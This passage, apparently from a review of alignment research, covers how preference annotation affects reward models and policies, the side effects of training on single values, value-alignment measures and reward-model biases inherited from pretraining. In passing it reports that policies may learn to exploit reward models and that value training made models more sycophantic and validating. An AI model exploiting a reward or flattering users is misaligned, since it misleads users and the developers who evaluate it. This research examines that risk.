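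This is some of the best evidence that reasons can improve a policy through the reward model. But only the judges trained on reasons received information from Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, so part of the gain may come from Gemini's knowledge rather than from learning reasons. Comparing human reasons with Gemini's on the same pairs would help separate these effects.

Lai and colleagues also combine accuracy and soundness in a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the choice and the reason are right. On HelpSteer3, its correlation with the policy's results was 0.95, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. Much of this difference seems to come from the one policy that collapsed. For the six judges in the table above, the correlations work out to 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is still the better predictor of the policy's results, but six judges are too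 few to say by how much.

Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and by the quality of the answers they produced with a half-billion-parameter policy. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier benchmarks of personal preference had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but with only six reward models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

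### What a study should report

To show that better annotation improved RLHF, a study must trace the annotation's effect through to the policy and rule out other explanations.

| What to report | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The same training with only the new annotation removed | More data, better answers or a stronger labeler caused the gain |
| Agreement among annotators on the test pairs | The accuracy looks low or high only because of the labels |
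| Results on pairs that differ in the annotated value but match in length and quality | The reward model learned a feature that merely accompanies the value |
| Several training runs with the same starting policy, prompts and settings | The gain came from chance or from a better match with the policy |
| Grades from people, or from a judge that supplied neither the labels nor the reward, with a correction for length | The policy learned to exploit the reward model |

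Repeated runs matter because the differences are often small. Wang and colleagues name random variation in RLHF as one reason the reward model with the best benchmark score didn't always produce the best policy.

Studies that use DPO have no separate reward model to examine, but they can test whether the reward implied by the policy, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is higher for the chosen answer in held-out pairs. They also need to grade new answers from the policy, because a policy can rank two existing answers correctly and still rarely write anything like the better one.

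When the annotations concern values, the best graders are the people who made the annotations, or others who hold the same values. If annotators chose gentler messages to the brother, they can judge whether the trained policy's new messages are gentle in the way they meant. A language model used as a grader might give high marks to any message that opens with sympathy.

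## What changes besides the annotated values?

Suppose annotators prefer messages that are gentle with the brother, and the trained policy writes gentler ones. The policy may also have become vaguer about their mother's diagnosis, or quicker to agree with whatever the sister proposes. A developer who tests only for gentleness won't notice these other changes.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how the models' behavior changed on 66 values. They used DPO and SFT, so the results are about policies rather than separate reward models.

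### Forty-nine single-value training sets

The values come from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which other researchers had already split into 211 rules. Liu and colleagues kept 66 rules that a single reply can follow or break, such as avoiding a preachy tone, giving honest feedback on creative work and being considerate towards third parties. They left out rules about extreme risks because models refused to write the contrasting bad answers.

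They then looked for these values in 334,610 preference pairs from six datasets: HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback, Community Alignment and WildFeedback. They used a Qwen model to judge which answer in each pair better followed each value, asking it the same question that Buyl and colleagues had asked GPT-4o. They counted a pair as relevant to a value if the model's probabilities of picking the two answers differed by at least 0.5.

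By this standard, 82 percent of the pairs were relevant to at least one value. The share is this high because the 66 values include avoiding padding and unnecessary caveats, and two answers to almost any prompt differ in those. Bhatia and colleagues, who found earlier that most pairs have a very small value gap, measured stances on topics such as abortion.

Many pairs were relevant to several values, so an algorithm assigned each pair to at most one, favoring the value with the clearest difference. Forty-nine values received 4,000 pairs each. Liu and colleagues dropped the other 17 from the DPO experiments because the public datasets had too few suitable pairs.

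They trained four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. SFT can set much of a model's stance before preference training, so they first ran SFT on 19,748 examples from which a judge had removed anything relevant to the 66 values. They then trained each model with DPO on each of the 49 sets, which produced 196 policies. For comparison, they trained the base models with SFT alone, on 5,000 synthetic answers per value.

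### Measuring transfer from one value to another

The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values favor different actions. In one, a user expects frost and wants a plain yes or no on whether to prune the roses today. A confident answer would give the user what they asked for, but it would be more careful to explain that the answer depends on local conditions. A language model scored how well each reply followed the two values. A policy's alignment with a value is its average score, from 0 to 1, over all scenarios that involve the value.

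Let $a$ be the alignment with value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ the alignment afterwards. The transfer from $v_1$ to $v_2$ is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

If alignment rises from 0.6 to 0.7, training has closed a quarter of the remaining gap (0.1/0.4), and the transfer is 0.25. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.45, the policy has lost a quarter of the alignment it had, and the transfer is −0.25. An earlier version of the measure divided by the remaining gap in both directions, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 would have counted as −2 instead of −0.11.

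Training closed an average of 26 to 42 percent of the gap on the intended value, depending on the model and method, but it also changed alignment with other values. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the trained value's alignment score rose by an average of 0.17, while the scores of other values moved up or down by an average of 0.10. Each value appears in about 340 scenarios, so chance alone would produce an average change of 0.03 at most. In the worst case, a policy lost 79 percent of its alignment with a value it wasn't being trained on.

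These scores measure priorities, because the two values in a scenario favor different actions. A policy that follows one value more often will generally follow the other less, so the test can't show a policy getting better or worse on every value at once. Some of the drops in score may be harmless. For example, a policy that stops padding its answers may score lower on thoroughness in cases where nobody needed it.

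### Which values moved together

The side effects were similar across models. When Liu and colleagues compared the full set of transfers in any two of the four DPO-trained models, the correlation was between 0.89 and 0.93. This doesn't prove that models connect values in the same way, because all four learned from the same preference pairs. A pair assigned to "avoid padding" may also contrast a confident answer with a hedged one, and every model trained on it would learn from both differences. The SFT experiments used different data, and their transfers correlated with those from DPO at only 0.58 to 0.69. Some of the similarity therefore probably comes from the particular pairs, but much of it doesn't depend on them.

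Liu and colleagues grouped 266 values by how a language model represents each one internally. Other researchers had found these values in real conversations with Claude.

| Group | What its values have in common |
|---|---|
| Attunement | Supporting users' relationships and emotional growth |
| Rigor | Careful reasoning, objectivity and high-quality work |
| Stewardship | The long-term welfare of society and of third parties |
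| Integrity | Professional norms, truth-seeking and intellectual honesty |

They then applied the same grouping to the 49 trained values. Training on values in the same group tended to shift the other values in similar ways. The grouping matched the measured shifts 2.61 standard deviations better than random groups did, compared with 1.62 and 0.95 for two existing classifications.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied side effects that users would notice. They built training sets for 15 values from four of the same datasets. They kept pairs in which only one answer expressed the value, and swapped the labels if that answer was the rejected one. They then trained eight models with DPO. Training on a value also increased related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Positive values made the models safer, but all 15 values, including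 honesty and privacy, made the models more validating and sycophantic.

If training on each of the 15 values produces the same change, that change may have little to do with the values. DPO on these datasets could produce it whichever pairs a developer picks, so the important comparison is with a policy trained on randomly chosen pairs. The sets also differ greatly in size and quality. The empathy set has 66,509 pairs, but human annotators confirmed the intended value in only 38 percent of the examples they checked. The violence set has just 637 pairs, and annotators confirmed the value in 99 percent of those they checked.

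### Why definitions are a poor guide

Developers usually choose labels by reading their definitions. Liu and colleagues tested how well these definitions predict side effects. They embedded each definition, measured the similarity between each pair, and checked whether transfer was higher between values with similar definitions. The rank correlation was 0.05, so similarity between definitions barely predicted transfer.

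Methods based on a model's internal activations worked much better. For each value, the model wrote some replies that supported it and others that opposed it. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of reply is called a persona vector. The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45. No method based on similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer isn't.

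Two of the listed values, giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's chosen approach after voicing concerns, have compatible definitions. However, the correlation of 0.05 gives no support for expecting that training on one will leave the other unchanged or improve it.

Definitions may still be useful. The test used a small embedding model, and a careful person or a strong language model might foresee more. Liu and colleagues had also removed near-duplicates by hand, and those were the values whose similar definitions would most likely have meant similar effects. The same embedding model did substantially better when it compared example replies instead of definitions. Anyone choosing labels would do well to write a few answers that follow each value and a few that break it, and compare those.

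Even a correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80 percent of the variation in rank unexplained. A small trial run is a far better predictor. The transfers measured in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model correlated at 0.93 with those in the 32-billion-parameter one when both were trained with DPO on the same pairs.

### The Value Alignment Tax

Some values might be impossible to change without changing others. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) propose a way to measure how tightly values are linked during training. They use Schwartz's ten values, divided into 56 narrower ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and narrow value, it wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, 29,568 actions in total. In one scene, a father makes pancakes while his wife gets ready for work. He expresses hedonism by pouring on plenty of maple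 syrup, and suppresses it by cooking for the children instead of having the coffee he wants.

The model under test gives its judgment of each action on a five-point scale, which Chen and Shen convert to a score between −1 and 1, reversing the sign for actions that suppress the value. Let $\delta_s(w)$ be the change in the score for value $w$ in scene $s$ after an intervention aimed at value $v$. Their first measure divides the average change in $w$ by the size of the gain on the target:

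$$\tilde\delta_v(w) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_s[\delta_s(w)]}{|\mathrm{Gain}(v)|}.$$

If the target gains 0.4 and another value shifts by 0.1, the result is 0.25.

The tax itself measures whether values shift in the same scenes. If $R_{uw}$ is the rank correlation, across scenes, between the changes in values $u$ and $w$, then

$$\mathrm{VAT}(u) = \sqrt{\sum_w R_{uw}^2}, \qquad \mathrm{nVAT} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{u,w} R_{uw}^2}.$$

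The first formula gives the tax for one value, and the second gives the tax for the whole system. Neither measures how far the values moved, because a rank correlation can be as high for tiny changes as for large ones.

Chen and Shen mostly steered models by putting example decisions in the prompt. They tried to strengthen security and to weaken power, stimulation and hedonism in four models. The gains ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, while the system-wide tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. They stress that similar gains can come with different taxes. When they tried to weaken power, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 0.11 with a tax of 0.09, and GPT-4o-mini gained 0.12 with a tax of 0.14.

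The opposite comparison is less favorable to the measure. Gemini gained 0.83 on weakening hedonism and GPT-4o-mini gained 0.06, but both had a tax of 0.13. If changing a value causes the tax, the tax should depend more on how much the value changed.

The reported figures are also hard to interpret. The formula gives at least 1 when it includes each value's perfect correlation with itself, so Chen and Shen must have left those correlations out or scaled the result differently. Values that shift independently will show some correlation by chance, typically about 0.11 across the roughly 80 scenes in the test set. The main results don't include a chance level, so it is unclear how much of the tax reflects real relationships between values.

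Conformity, tradition and security repeatedly had the highest tax. These three are neighbors in Schwartz's circle of values, which places compatible values side by side. Chen and Shen take this as a sign that models' values are organized like people's. The pattern at least suggests what to test, so someone who trains a policy to value family duty should check whether it has also become more deferential to rules.

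Only one model, Qwen3-4B, was fine-tuned to weaken power as a value. From the second checkpoint on, DPO's gains were between 0.10 and 0.13, while SFT never gained more than 0.03. The paper's text describes SFT as having the higher gain at a modest tax, but its table shows that SFT had a low tax and gained very little. None of these experiments used a reward model.

### What the base model brings

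A reward model begins as a language model, so it may already favor some values before it is trained on any preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated this with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Instead of sampling answers, they had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary to find the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring one-word answers. They compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The highest-scoring answer was "Love" for the model built on Google's Gemma and "Freedom" for the one built on Meta's Llama.

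Christian and colleagues tested whether this difference was general by giving ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing. They used a psychologists' dictionary that sorts words into agency, such as "success" and "skills", and communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

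The difference is one of degree. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based ones. Still, agency and communion resemble the two reasons for telling the brother about his mother: his independence and his family duty. A reward model's base model might determine which reason it favors if the preference data don't.

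### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Different developers had trained most of the ten reward models, so Christian and colleagues examined the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. The same difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

They also used the algebra behind DPO to treat one model as the result of training another on a hidden reward, which depends on the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. This log ratio exaggerates differences between the models on tokens that both almost never write. If a meaningless token's probability goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9. For a word that goes from 0.1 to 0.4, it is 1.4. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the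 two probabilities, which reduces the first figure to almost zero and the second to 0.35.

With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the result, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion, and the gap generally grew with model size. This is strong evidence that the difference existed before preference training, although it doesn't identify which pretraining data or choices caused it.

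### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, using identical data and settings.

| Preference pairs | Base models | Difference at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 to 53,000 | Llama and Gemma | Remained |
| 77,000 | Llama and Gemma | Narrowed early, then stopped narrowing |
| 106,000 | Llama and Gemma | Mostly gone |
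| 106,000 | Qwen compared with either | Remained |
| More than 630,000 (another team's models) | Llama and Gemma | Remained large |

In the run with 77,000 pairs, the rankings settled about a third of the way through. The models had moved towards each other by then, with Gemma's scores rising for "choice" and Llama's for "families". Training on 630,000 pairs included an extra loss term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. That term may also have preserved the base model's values, so the result from this larger dataset doesn't show that ordinary training would fail with so much data.

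A threshold of around 100,000 pairs is high by current standards. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* reward model was trained on 82,000 pairs, though it was far larger than the models tested here, so the threshold may not apply to it.

The difference may last so long because general preference data contain few pairs that set agency against communion. If so, a few thousand pairs chosen for this contrast could reduce it more than another 100,000 ordinary ones. Christian and colleagues varied the source and amount of general data but didn't try targeted pairs.

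One-word answers are also very different from advice about a sick parent. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but reward models normally score much longer answers. Christian and colleagues didn't train policies on their reward models, so nobody knows yet how much of the difference reaches the people who use those policies.

### What developers can do

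The most obvious precaution is to check for changes in values that nobody annotated. Liu and colleagues showed in their experiments that this is feasible and that a developer can do it on a small model first. They measured side effects but did not try to correct them.

Arora and colleagues' findings are a reason to test for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a way to choose what else to test. For each of 3,602 values, a language model rated the risk that a GRPO-trained policy would become sycophantic if the judge overweighted that value. It rated 2,072 values as risky to some degree, which is too many to be much help, but gave only 15 the highest rating. These ratings are forecasts, so developers would still have to test the trained policy.

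A base model chosen for its values may not suit the policy. Christian and colleagues compared base models for reward models, and their one-word test is easy to run on any open model. But Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. A developer with a Llama policy who prefers Gemma's values would therefore have to weigh those values against the risk of worse PPO results, or use Gemma for both models.

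Comparisons between base models can also mislead. When *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave base models multiple-choice questions, the most common choice was always the first option listed. Unless the order of the options varies, this preference could be mistaken for a value.

Mixing data for several values should, in principle, keep any one of them from dominating. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 mixtures, each with 2,000 pairs for each of six values. They tested how well the policies kept to those values under pressure. In the conversation about roses, for instance, they inserted an overconfident reply as if the policy had written it, had the user say "Tell me more", and checked whether the policy went back to expressing uncertainty.

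Policies held to their values better when the six values had similar persona vectors, with a correlation of 0.43. Similar definitions made no significant difference (0.12). This is useful for a developer who wants a robust policy, but it favors mixtures of compatible values, whereas developers usually mix data to balance values that conflict, such as candor and tact. The experiment also didn't measure changes in values outside each mixture, so it doesn't show whether mixing reduces side effects.

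A more direct approach would be to remove the unwanted contrast from the pairs. If both drafts of the message give the diagnosis equally clearly and differ only in gentleness, the pair doesn't reward vagueness. Liu and colleagues assigned each pair to the value it showed most clearly, but they didn't require its two answers to match on the other 65. Comparing the results of training on matched and unmatched pairs for the same value would show how many of the side effects come from the data and how many from how the model links one value to another.
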